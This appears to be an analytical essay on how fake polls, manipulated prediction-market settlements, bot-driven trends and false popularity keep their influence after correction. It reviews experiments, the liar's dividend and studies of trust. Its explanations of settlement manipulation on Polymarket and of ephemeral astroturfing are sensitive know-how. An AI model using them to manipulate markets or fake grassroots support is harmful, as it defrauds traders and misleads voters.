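Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a candidate took a bribe, or odds of 1 to 4. A newspaper reports the bribe, and she thinks such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The paper then retracts the story. If she thinks a retraction is four times as likely when the story is false than when it is true, her odds return to 1 to 4. But if she suspects that lawyers forced the retraction, she may think it is only twice as likely, and her odds settle at 1 to 2, or about 33%. The retained share of the original increase is then 4/9, or about 0.44, even though she has reasoned correctly.

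Madsen and colleagues asked 101 people how reliable various sources were, and built a model from their answers. In the model, belief in the false claim stayed above its starting level after the retraction, and the sources lost credibility instead. A key assumption was that whoever makes the second report already knows about the first, so the two are not independent. When the participants answered questions about what had happened in the story, they showed the usual continued influence, but when asked directly for the probability of the claim, they lowered it below where it had started. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, add that many people accepted the model's assumptions but very few could carry out the update it required. So the model shows that continued influence can be reasonable, but it probably doesn't show that most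 people arrive at it by reasoning this way.

In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado found no continued influence. They told 200 Americans that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, which raised the average estimate of his guilt by about eight points on a 100-point scale. After a second prosecutor denied the accusation, the estimate returned roughly to its original level, whether or not the politician belonged to the participant's party. However, participants answered the same question three times, so they could easily have gone back to an earlier answer deliberately.

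In several of these studies, people do well when asked whether the claim is true, but worse when asked a different question that the claim could help them answer. With a fake poll, that question might be whether a candidate is worth a donation.

### When the false item is a number

The police message that the closet was empty was evidence that it held no paint, whereas Prakash's admission that he had made up his figures only removes a reason to believe that Bass led by 12 points. It does not show that she was behind. Readers who return to what they thought before the poll have reacted correctly, and they may well have thought that Bass was ahead, since the Kalshi price already put her chance at about 64%. Only the part of their confidence that came from the fake poll counts as continued influence.

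The gap theory suggests that a bare poll result should lose its influence easily once corrected. A 12-point lead explains little else, so retracting it leaves no gap, much as with the shop across the street. But polls seldom circulate as bare numbers. Median attributed the lead to Pratt's voters in its release, and a reader who hears that Bass is far ahead will think of other reasons, such as the advantages of being the sitting mayor, which remain after the poll is withdrawn.

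In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were fictitious, students who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than students who had received low ones. The scores had the same effect on people who had watched them do the task. In 1980 Anderson, Lepper and Ross linked this kind of persistence to the explanations people construct for a result while they still believe it. The scores resemble a retracted poll more than the warehouse fire does, because people believed a number and then learned that someone had made it up. But judging one's own ability is more personal than judging a mayoral race.

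*Anchoring* is the pull that a number already seen exerts on later estimates, even when people know it is unreliable. It should make a false number's influence last longer. In the best-known demonstration, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65, although the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question.

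A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number moved the estimates by 20 points, or about 36% of the difference. If the same proportion applied to a voter who expected a 5-point lead and then saw a fake 12-point lead, her estimate would move by about 2.5 points. In the earlier example, the fake moved an average of ten polls by only 0.7 points. The true effect of a fake poll is probably smaller, because few of the participants knew much about United Nations membership, whereas a voter may have seen several other polls. The wheel experiment also measured estimates immediately, so it does not show whether the effect lasts until election day.

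Experiments in which people believe a statistic, learn that it was false and only then make an estimate seem to be rare. Studies with deliberately biased polls come closest to the political case, though most measure voting rather than estimates. So the evidence on anchoring by a retracted poll is indirect. The wheel results show that a number can influence people who never believed it, and the false-score results show that a number people did believe can keep influencing them after it is corrected.

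People also treat polls and odds as evidence of what others believe. Someone who sees a price rise may conclude that others know something, and she may still believe this after learning that the poll behind the rise was fake, because she remembers the price moving and the newspapers covering the poll. Bass's own campaign leaders judged the Median poll genuine because several outlets had reported it. To discount the fake properly, a reader has to work out that the poll, the coverage and perhaps part of the price rise all came from one source. Few people will work this out unless a correction explains it.

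Correcting false good news about a politician may have a different effect from correcting a false accusation. Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) found in three experiments that people who learned that favourable information about a politician was false rated the politician lower than if they had never seen it. A retained share measured on such ratings would be negative. A fake poll lead is also a kind of good news, so the Median affair could have left some people with a lower opinion of Bass than if there had been no poll, particularly since she had promoted it herself. But a poll reports what other voters think, so people may not blame the candidate when it turns out to be false.

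### What this predicts for a brief distortion, and what to do about it

If this view is right, a false signal that lasts only minutes still influences the people who saw it after it is corrected. Correcting the paint report immediately worked no better than correcting it six messages later, so a fast correction would help mainly by limiting how many people see the falsehood. A price that was wrong for nine seconds would do almost no lasting harm because hardly anyone saw it, while a fake poll that circulated for four days could do much more. The effect on each reader should be smaller for a bare number than for one with a story attached, and larger if several outlets repeated it. The view would be wrong about polls if people who had seen a fake and its retraction gave the same estimates and made the same choices as people who had seen neither. Meta-analyses and recent deepfake experiments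 give better estimates of the effect's general size than the small studies of the 1990s.

In their review *Misinformation and Its Correction*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) recommend warning people before they meet a falsehood, repeating the correction and offering an alternative account to fill the gap. Each has limits. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that a detailed warning about this continued influence reduced people's reliance on retracted information but did not end it. In *Correcting campaign misinformation*, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative account on a real claim rather than a story invented for the laboratory. They showed 1,841 people a fact-check of a claim from the 2017 British election that immigration from the European Union was hurting the National Health Service.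 The fact-check gave a different cause for the health service's problems and corrected people's beliefs, but the improvement did not last.

The natural replacement for a fake poll's figures is the figures from genuine polls. A correction could give these and also explain how the faker made up the numbers and which other reports relied on them. Median's notice explained why the polls existed but gave readers no better estimate of the race. A newsroom that had noticed Median was missing from the main polling databases could also have told readers this when it first reported Bass's lead, before any correction.

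## The view that the harm lies in what people did before the correction

On this view, most of the harm of a fake lies in losses that a correction cannot undo. Even if a correction returned everyone who saw a fake poll to their earlier opinion, it would not bring back lost donations or reopen a race, as McMorrow's case suggests.

How much harm remains after a correction depends on what people did and how soon they did it. A trader who notices quickly can sell at a small loss, and a donor can give to someone else next time. Exposing Median the same afternoon would have been too late for the accounts that bought Bass contracts within minutes of her campaign's post, but most voters would not act for weeks (if a fake poll changes votes at all, which is disputed). The argument is most convincing for acts that are final, such as a ballot or a payout, and for acts that change the signal itself.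 For example, the real plays that a song attracts through bots can keep it on a trending list after the bots have stopped.

### Ten seconds that decide a bet

The best measurements of actions that can't be undone come from bets on the price of Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high after five minutes as it was at the start. The manipulation it describes used ordinary trades and no AI-written content, so it applies to AI fakes only by analogy.

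Until August 2026, Polymarket settled these contracts by comparing two instantaneous readings of a Bitcoin price combined from several exchanges. Bitcoin moved by less than 0.07% in half of all five-minute periods, so a modest purchase of Bitcoin at the end could decide the result. A manipulator could buy the "up" contract on Polymarket and then, in the last ten seconds, buy enough Bitcoin on Binance, a large exchange, to lift the price above its starting level.

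Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before this contract launched in February 2026 with trading in the eight weeks after. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was 50% higher after the launch. The final surge was much larger when the contract was still near even odds, which is when a push could most easily change the outcome.

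The price then partly reversed. On average, about a tenth of the last ten seconds' movement disappeared in the next ten seconds, and about a quarter did in contracts near even odds. Before the launch there was no detectable reversal. The share of a push's effect that remained is unknown, but it could well be close to zero, because Bitcoin's price also moves for genuine reasons in those ten seconds and those movements would not be expected to reverse. A reversal of a quarter would appear if pushes caused about a quarter of the variation and then vanished completely, or if they caused more of it and vanished only in part.

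However, the payout is not reversed after the correction. Among contracts whose price implied at least a 90% chance for one side ten seconds before the end, the underdog normally won 1% of the time. When a large burst of trading went against the favourite, the underdog won 34% of the time. Someone who had bought the underdog at 5 cents would have received 34 cents on average, minus the cost of moving the price. Some of those upsets must have been genuine, since a burst of buying raises a price whatever the buyer's motive.

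To see who lost money, Dai and colleagues labelled as manipulated the tenth of contracts with the most lopsided trading in the last ten seconds, 1,613 in all. In these contracts 821 accounts gained $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost the rest. Dai and colleagues picked the 821 partly because each had made at least $2,000 in such contracts, so the group was bound to show a profit. But the same accounts roughly broke even in all the other contracts, so general trading skill is an unlikely explanation. An announcement from Singapore Management University, where Yu teaches, put the loss to ordinary participants at about $1.28 million. That figure probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, while the larger sums come from the November 2026 version.

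The best evidence that people were pushing the Bitcoin price on purpose is that the extra trading at the end of near-even contracts disappeared after Polymarket changed its settlement rule. From 14 August it settled the five-minute contract on the average price over 60 seconds. A distortion of size $D$ that lasts $d$ seconds shifts an average over $W$ seconds by only $Dd/W$, so a ten-second push had a sixth of its former effect. Ordinary Bitcoin buyers would have had no reason to respond to the new rule. The 921 accounts that had profited in the eleven weeks before the change made $3,168 per manipulated contract in that period and $6 afterwards. Accounts chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse later in any case, but hardly by that much.

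A longer contract also helps, because the price has more time to move away from the point where a push could matter. In the researchers' model, $n$ orders arrive before the push. With probability $\pi$ an order comes from someone who knows the asset's true value, and otherwise it is a random purchase or sale. If $n$ is even, a push changes the result only when purchases and sales have exactly balanced, which happens with probability

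$$m_n = \binom{n}{n/2}\left(\frac{1-\pi^2}{4}\right)^{n/2}$$

If one order in five is informed, the figure is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 8% after thirty. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits the prediction, since the imbalance at the end rose by only 7% and the price did not reverse afterwards.

Dai and colleagues note that election contracts are safer because traders cannot control who wins. A fake poll carries the same danger as a contract whose outcome traders can control when someone acts on a reading at a fixed moment. American parties have used polling thresholds to decide who may take part in primary debates, and a fake included in the average on the qualifying date could keep a candidate off the stage even if an editor deleted it a week later. Similarly, shareholders who sold United Airlines stock during the false bankruptcy report of 2008 did not get their losses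 back when the price recovered. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the effect of a fake that lasts for hours but would do little against Wedgewood, whose polls circulated for four months.

### When false popularity becomes real

In *cumulative advantage*, early popularity attracts more popularity. Trending lists encourage it because they show what others have chosen and put popular items where people look first. Salganik and Watts (2009) measured this in an online market where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. When the site displayed download counts but arranged the songs at random, a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and 7% for an average one. When the site sorted the songs by popularity, the chance rose to almost 50% for the most popular song and fell to about 5% for an average one.

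*Leading the Herd Astray*, an earlier study by the two researchers, published in 2008, used the same kind of market to test a false ranking, with 12,207 participants. In two copies of the market, the researchers let a true ranking build up and then inverted it. The most downloaded song swapped places and download counts with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later visitors added downloads to the false counts. Another group saw no counts, so their downloads showed which songs people liked without influence from others. The researchers did not tell visitors about the inversion, so the experiment shows what happens to a false signal that nobody corrects.

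For most songs, the false popularity became real. The best songs recovered in the long run, according to the summary in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), but popularity matched people's tastes less well than before, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. The missing downloads are the kind of loss this view emphasises. Some visitors presumably tried the weak songs at the top, liked none of them and left, so the good songs' later recovery did not help them.

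Van de Rijt's (2019) reanalysis of the data, *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, is more optimistic. The inversion had favoured the less-liked song in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 the false lead shrank as the experiment went on. The biggest swap was between the top song and the bottom song. Among the second half of visitors, the former top song had 99 downloads to the other's 58 in one market, and 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt counts both as recoveries, but 75 to 74 is effectively a tie, and the experiment ended before it was clear where the counts would settle.

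The effect of false votes on comments lasted longer. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe an experiment on an unnamed news discussion site. Over five months, they gave 4,049 new comments a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote, and compared them with the rest of the 101,281 comments in the study. They chose the comments at random because, as Aral told MIT News, it is otherwise hard to distinguish a good comment from one that is doing well because of its early votes.

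The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first person to see an untouched comment, and false up-votes raised final scores by 25% on average. Readers did not push these scores back down, but they did correct false down-votes by giving those comments extra up-votes. This may be partly because users of the site tended to up-vote anyway. A comment also has a short life and gets few votes compared with a song in a market of thousands of visitors, so better judgement has less time to take effect.

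In 2014 van de Rijt and three colleagues tested the effect of early success on four real sites: the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, the petition site Change.org and Wikipedia (Healy 2014). On Kickstarter, they randomly gave zero, one or four donations to projects that had none. Projects given four donations attracted about eight times as many later donations as projects given none, but only 1.9 times as many as projects given one, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. The gifts did not change how many projects reached their funding goal. On Epinions, reviews given four fake positive ratings attracted 19% more positive ratings than reviews given none, and 9% fewer than reviews given one.

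Stony Brook University, where van de Rijt then worked, summarised the result by saying that larger early success did not bring larger later success. Petitions responded least. The original test on 200 petitions found no significant effect. When van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 petitions, the extra signatures attracted only a few more. The first fake supporter seems to matter most, perhaps because few people want to be the first to back something.

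### When a false lead corrects itself

According to Van de Rijt, these differences arise because a worse option keeps its false lead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its displayed share of choices so far. Suppose 15% of people would choose an option if left alone, and a false count shows that 95% have chosen it. If people go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. The displayed share then falls, which makes the next people less likely to choose it, and this continues until the better option leads.

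A small extension of this reasoning shows how long the distortion lasts. Let $q$ be the share who would choose the option unaided, $p$ the share on display, and $s$ the strength of social influence, so that the next person chooses it with probability $q + s(p - q)$. If the count starts with $n_0$ false choices and later reaches a total of $n$, the retained share of the initial excess is approximately

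$$R_n = \left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{1-s}$$

If nobody pays attention to the crowd, $s$ is 0 and real choices dilute the false ones, as honest polls dilute a fake one in an average. If $s$ is one half and a counter starts with 1,000 false choices, half of the distortion remains when the total reaches 4,000, and a tenth remains when it reaches 100,000.

Deleting the fake choices does not fix this. If the platform removes the 1,000 fake choices when the total is 4,000, the remaining 3,000 are all real, but many came from people who saw an inflated count. In this example, a third of the original distortion remains in those 3,000 choices. The list therefore stays wrong even after the platform removes every bot.

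Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough for a false lead to disappear. He recruited 5,068 people online and gave them seven choices, each between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music, or two film stars running for president. One group saw no counts. A larger group saw counts that initially showed about 93% choosing the option that people liked less. A third group started with the same false counts, but each person could choose only from the options that two earlier participants had picked, much as someone sees only what friends share. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose the less-liked option.

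| Choice | No counts | False counts | False counts, limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3 | 37.9 | 42.4 |
| Wallpaper | 40.2 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Visual test | 31.2 | 33.7 | 40.8 |
| Modern art | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.6 |
| Music | 40.7 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Elections | 39.6 | 42.6 | 53.6 |
| Green ideas | 31.0 | 35.5 | 55.1 |

Most of the choices misdirected by the false counts came early. The first hundred people who saw false counts chose the less-liked option about half the time. Later participants chose it less often, and it lost its lead in all seven questions. Because most people arrived after the lead had shrunk, its average share across the whole group was only about two points higher than among people who saw no counts.

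With a limited view, the less-liked option stayed ahead in two of the seven questions, those about elections and green ideas. Many participants could not choose the better option because they were not shown it. Real platforms fall between the two designs. A chart that anyone can scroll through resembles the second column of figures, and a feed that mostly shows people what is already popular is closer to the third.

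These results are less reassuring for polls than for songs. Van de Rijt defines the better option as the one people choose when they see no counts, and false leads shrink because each visitor can listen to a song and decide for herself. A donor who reads that a candidate is in single digits can't check that herself. The candidate's value also changes, since a campaign that loses donors becomes a worse prospect for the next one. Van de Rijt excludes cases where people's choices change an option's value, such as bank runs and technologies that are worth more when many people use them. A primary candidate who needs money to stay in the race seems to be another such case. If McMorrow's account is right, the fake poll helped bring about the result it reported.

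### Fake trends, bots and AI swarms

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas et al., 2019) describes a way of faking grassroots support, or "astroturfing", on Twitter's trending list in Turkey. One operator had many accounts each post a keyword once, then delete the posts at roughly the same time. After the keyword reached the trending list, ordinary users began to post about it, and their posts stayed up.

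A follow-up, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), found that the accounts usually posted within about a minute of one another and deleted everything before the keyword appeared on the trending list. Anyone who then looked up the keyword would find mainly real people discussing it. Deleting false posts is normally the remedy, but here the attackers deleted the posts themselves and the keyword still trended. Real users did take up the fake trends, though some of them might have posted about the same subjects anyway.

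Fake activity can also make a betting market look more popular than it is. Beyoud (2025) reported that Columbia University researchers had examined wash trading on Polymarket, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, and concluded that it made up an average of 25% of all trading on the platform over three years. Someone who reads high volume as a sign that many people have weighed in would be too confident in the price, even if the price itself were undistorted. The finding does not show how many real traders the fake activity attracted, or that AI was involved.

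AI could make these methods harder to detect. Researchers recognised the Turkish bots partly by their meaningless strings of words, but a language model can write thousands of sensible, varied posts for little money. The timing would still look suspicious unless the operator used software to spread the posts out.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of a more ambitious kind of manipulation, in which a "swarm" of AI agents coordinate with one another, join online communities and create the appearance of a consensus. They add that the eventual impact is not predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea to African politics and describes accounts that could hold long conversations, answer criticism, change their story and build up credibility over time. It also suggests that operators could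 give each account cues of culture and political identity so that it passes for a member of the group. Neither paper measures how many people a swarm has influenced.

The older experiments support part of the warning by showing that false popularity changes what early visitors choose, and the Turkish case shows that simple software can fake popularity on a large platform. No one has tested whether conversation makes the effect bigger or longer-lasting, and there are reasons to expect either outcome. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, 37% of the participants' answers were wrong too. The figure fell to 9% when one other person gave the right answer. A swarm might produce near-unanimity in a small forum, but a single real dissenter could undo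 much of its effect. The Kickstarter result also suggests that extra fake supporters add little after the first.

On the other side, a swarm can keep going. The false counts in the experiments were a single push at the start, which real choices then outnumbered. Suppose instead that fakes make up a constant fraction $f$ of all new choices. In the same simple model, the displayed share settles above its natural level by

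$$p - q = \frac{f(1-q)}{1-(1-f)s}$$

If 20% of people would choose an option unaided, a tenth of all choices are fake and $s$ is again one half, the displayed share settles at about 35%, and about 27% of real people choose the option. The distortion does not fade while the fakes continue. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of $f$ or $s$ for AI-run accounts on a real platform, so the calculation shows why a persistent campaign could do more harm than the experiments suggest, but not that any campaign has done so.

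## The view that what lasts is distrust of the signal

When a platform announces that it has deleted fake supporters, users learn that some of the popularity they saw was false, and a few will doubt the next genuine trend. Some writers think this doubt is the main lasting effect. Similarly, a market price can return to its proper level while people remain less willing to rely on prices.

Andrew Hall makes this argument about betting odds in his Free Systems essay of December 2025. He imagines October 2028, with JD Vance and Mark Cuban level in the presidential race. Vance's price surges, and CNN, which has a partnership with Kalshi, covers it in detail. Democrats call the market rigged, and *The New York Times* reports a claim that Saudi-backed traders placed the bets. Republicans accuse Democrats of trying to censor real information, and nobody can quickly establish who is right.

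Hall expects such a spike to move few votes. He cites field experiments in which telling people that a race was close barely changed turnout, and he thinks traders in a busy market might reverse the spike before the broadcast ends. But he argues that the political fallout may "vastly outweigh the direct effect on election outcomes". He compares this to the scandal over Russian advertisements on Facebook in 2016, in which he thinks the panic and accusations mattered more than the advertisements.

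### Accusations in 1916 and 2024

In 1916 the Republican Charles Evans Hughes led President Woodrow Wilson in New York's election betting. Democrats did not want Wilson to look like the loser, so they called the market rigged, and newspapers printed the accusation. The accusation was worth making because people took the odds seriously. A 1905 *Washington Post* article, which Hall quotes, said ordinary voters followed the odds "with feverish interest".

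Wilson won narrowly, but one upset is no evidence of rigging. The charge did no obvious lasting damage either, since newspapers kept printing odds for decades. Rhode and Strumpf's collection of those odds runs to 1944.

The French investor who bet heavily on Trump in 2024 was probably not manipulating anything. But Trump's lead on Polymarket was much larger than his lead in the polls, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some observers thought the bets were an attempt to create excitement about him on social media. The episode also raised fears of foreign interference. If the investor's bets reflected good information, there was no distortion to correct, but the accusation still gave people a reason to distrust the odds.

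A similar suspicion arose in August 2026. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) described heavy bets on the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a suggestion that they might be meant to influence the odds. One of the accounts placing the bets had previously bet only on a ceasefire. Manipulators, insiders and wealthy supporters might all trade like this, and the price alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

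These cases show that accusations are easy to make and hard to settle. They do not show that people then use the signal less.

### What suspicion did to good prices

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested this with students at the University of Exeter. Each session had eight traders and four managers. In each of fourteen rounds, a computer picked X, Y or Z as the true state. If it picked Y, four traders learned that the state was not X, and the other four learned that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but together they had enough information to work it out.

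The traders then had two minutes to trade three securities, one for each state. The security for the true state paid 10 units of experimental money and the others paid nothing, so its price should have ended up highest. The managers saw the prices of completed trades and voted on a policy. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, a policy that matched a false state cost 400, and the status quo earned 100. Voting for a state's policy is worthwhile when the manager's confidence $p$ in that state satisfies $400p - 400(1-p) > 100$, or $p$ above 62.5%.

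In eight of the fourteen rounds, two traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for a state that the manipulators knew was false. In half the sessions, everyone learned before each round whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that the chance was 50%.

| Round | Highest price showed the true state | Managers' votes that followed the highest price | Votes for a different policy | Votes for the status quo |
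|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 8% | 2% |
| No manipulators, but 50% suspicion | 95% | 76% | 11% | 13% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Manipulators, with 50% suspicion | 68% | 58% | 21% | 21% |

The second row matters most for this view because prices were as informative as in the first row, but managers relied on them less. Always following the highest price would have earned them an average of 374 units a round, while their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less. Suspicion does not explain the whole loss, since managers who knew there were no manipulators also gave up about 9% of what they could have earned.

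When manipulators were present, the prices were worse but still useful: a manager who always followed them would have beaten the status quo on average. The managers' actual votes did worse than the status quo because so many managers voted against the market instead of ignoring it.

The experiment is limited evidence about real polls and odds. It had only seven sessions of each kind, and the managers adopted the right policy less often under suspicion, but the fall from 93% to 76% was only marginally significant. A 50% chance of manipulation is also far higher than most people would assign to an established market. The suspicion came from the instructions, not from the exposure of an earlier fake, and the experiment did not involve AI.

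The evidence on whether distrust lasts is suggestive. After every round, participants learned the true state and whether manipulators had been present, and Choo and colleagues found no systematic change in voting as participants gained experience. But the instructions gave the same 50% chance of manipulators being present before every round, so the managers had a new reason for suspicion each time.

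### Why distrust can outlast a false price

The retained share does not measure how much people believe a signal once it is back at its undistorted level. Suppose a reader thinks a candidate is equally likely to be ahead or behind. She thinks a genuine poll shows a lead 80% of the time if the candidate is ahead and 20% of the time if not, and that a fake shows a lead half the time either way. If $m$ is the chance she gives that a poll is fake, a published lead should raise her confidence to

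$$P(\text{ahead}\mid\text{lead}) = 0.8(1-m) + 0.5m$$

If she trusts the poll completely, this is 80%. If she suspects that one poll in five is fake, it is 74%, and if she suspects one in two, it is 65%. News that an editor has deleted a fake from a polling average may raise her suspicion $m$. If it does, she will learn less from every honest poll she reads. A fast correction limits the distortion but does not prevent this.

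The loss in this example is moderate, and it could shrink if she later saw polls prove accurate. But elections give few opportunities for that. Distrust might even reinforce itself if people who distrust polls refuse to answer them, because pollsters would then miss those people and make real errors.

### The liar's dividend

Distrust can also help people evade true evidence. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake when people know that fakes exist. The main test is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), a set of five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about, or in some cases watched, a real incident in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented response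 in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

For written stories, both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary between people). In one experiment, 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, against 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. The denials also raised support among members of the other party. Another experiment by the same team found that a fact-check can remove the gain.

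For video, the false claim failed in three of four tests. It worked only in the November 2022 test of the version that blamed opponents, just after the midterm elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of deepfakes or stronger party feeling at election time could explain that result.

A later experiment found a large effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, a real clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Each participant saw one of two politicians, then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale after the false claim, and at about 3.0 after the apology. Those who read the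 false claim were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated, though on average they were close to undecided.

The two studies may be compatible. Schiff and colleagues compared the claim about video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, so part of the gap could come from the damage done by admitting the offence. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the total effect. The German participants also did not know the politicians, while some of the American participants had already seen the videos they were asked to doubt.

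Neither study found that a single false claim changed trust in the media much. Schiff and colleagues found that trust was about the same after the claim as after silence. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the reporting was accurate. In the German study, trust was the same after the claim and the apology. People who thought the clip was fake did trust the media less, but they may already have distrusted it. So public awareness that fakes are possible helps liars in particular cases, but there is little evidence that each lie adds to general distrust.

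No experiment seems to have tested whether a losing candidate gains by calling a genuine poll fake. Most people see polls as text and numbers, so the findings on written stories are probably the better guide, and a candidate may gain from the tactic. Trump called polls fake and rigged during the 2026 campaign, according to *民调：仅25%美国人相信政治民调能准确预测选票结果* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He had made such claims long before that year's fake pollsters appeared, so their exposure did not create the tactic, but it gave him real examples to point to.

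### When people should trust a signal less

Some of the lost trust is deserved, since anyone who heard about the Median affair ought to be warier of unknown pollsters. In the formula above, the harm comes from a value of $m$ that is too high, but some readers' value was probably too low before August 2026. The harm depends on whether people distrust only the signals that are easy to fake or all of them.

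Betting odds deserve some caution even when nobody manipulates them. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) summarises research by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang on more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. The side the price favoured won in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These figures do not show that the prices were bad, since some favourites should lose, and Kalshi and Polymarket had more contracts on hard-to-predict details such as a candidate's exact winning margin. It is harder to excuse that prices for the same presidential contract differed between platforms, and that on 62 of the 65 days before the election the Harris and Trump prices did not add up to $1.

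There is some evidence that people can tell when to distrust a signal. In the four sessions of Choo and colleagues' experiment where prices were always informative, 75% to 88% of the managers' votes in rounds with manipulators followed the market, compared with 34% to 69% in the other ten sessions. With so few sessions, this difference could be due to chance, and the managers were still too suspicious overall.

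Telling good polls from bad ones is harder because an honest newcomer can look just like a fake. Radcliffe and colleagues explain that pollsters often leave a firm, start their own and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation, so Wedgewood's story did not seem strange. Greenwood reports that Zachary Donnini, of the polling site PollHub, put his own money towards a Wedgewood poll to support young pollsters. That experience gives donors and aggregators good reason to be stricter with new firms, which will also make things harder for honest beginners.

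Some of the reaction extended beyond new firms to polling as a whole. McMorrow, whose campaign Wedgewood may have damaged, wrote that "Polling is broken." The day after the exposure, Faria (2026) blamed the whole industry in *The polling industry keeps falling for (and promoting) fake polls*, although poll analysts had exposed Wedgewood.

### Trust in polls after the exposures of 2026

Greene wrote that Wedgewood's admission had shaken trust in polling before the midterms, but the surveys cannot confirm this. On 13 August, four days before Median withdrew its polls, Rasmussen Reports' *Only 28% Trust Political Polls* found that half of voters distrusted most political polls. On 30 October, ten days after Wedgewood's admission, Politico published a survey in which 25% of Americans said that political polls correctly estimate votes, as quoted in Political Wire's *Americans Don't Trust Polls*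 (2026). The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the gap between 28% and 25% does not show that trust fell.

According to 凤凰网, Politico linked the low figure to a long-standing complaint that pollsters fail to reach Republicans, and 41% of its respondents said polls tend to underestimate one party or the other. Polls may also understate distrust of polls, because the people who distrust them most may not take part.

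Broader surveys show that trust was low before either exposure. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) describes a survey that finished on 10 August. Public television and radio ranked highest among information sources, yet only 27% of Americans trusted them a great deal or quite a bit. People still ranked traditional media above other sources, which suggests that low trust need not be indiscriminate.

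Politics may affect trust in published information far more than fakes do. In the same survey, AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, during which the presidency changed parties, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The share of Americans who said it was easy to know whether information is true hardly changed, despite two years of rapid improvement in AI-made text and video, and stood at 37% in 2026. No comparable survey seems to have tracked trust in betting odds before and after a manipulation came to light.

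## Do prices and odds return to where they were?

The view that traders undo false prices is the easiest of the four to test, because prices are recorded for every minute of trading, while trust has to be inferred from surveys. The hard part is knowing where the price would have been without the distortion. Some researchers choose at random which prices to disturb, and others estimate the undisturbed path from related prices. Their results differ a good deal. In small prediction markets, more than half of a modest shock remained after two months, while an airline's shares lost three quarters of their value in minutes and regained most of it within two hours. Neither case involved AI, and the records of AI cases are thinner.

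### Random bets on 817 markets

Manifold is a prediction platform where users trade in its own currency, Mana. When Rasooly and Rozzi began their field experiment there in December 2023, a dollar bought 100 Mana, and users could turn Mana into charitable donations at the same rate but not back into dollars. Prices were still informative, since events that traders gave about a 40% chance happened about 40% of the time.

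The platform suited the experiment because it hosted thousands of markets at once. Over five months the two economists randomly assigned each market in their sample to one of three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third, the control group. They left out markets with fewer than ten traders, markets that would have cost more than 200 Mana to move, and markets due to close within 30 days. The remaining 817 markets covered subjects from artificial intelligence to the Oscars and had 27 traders on average.

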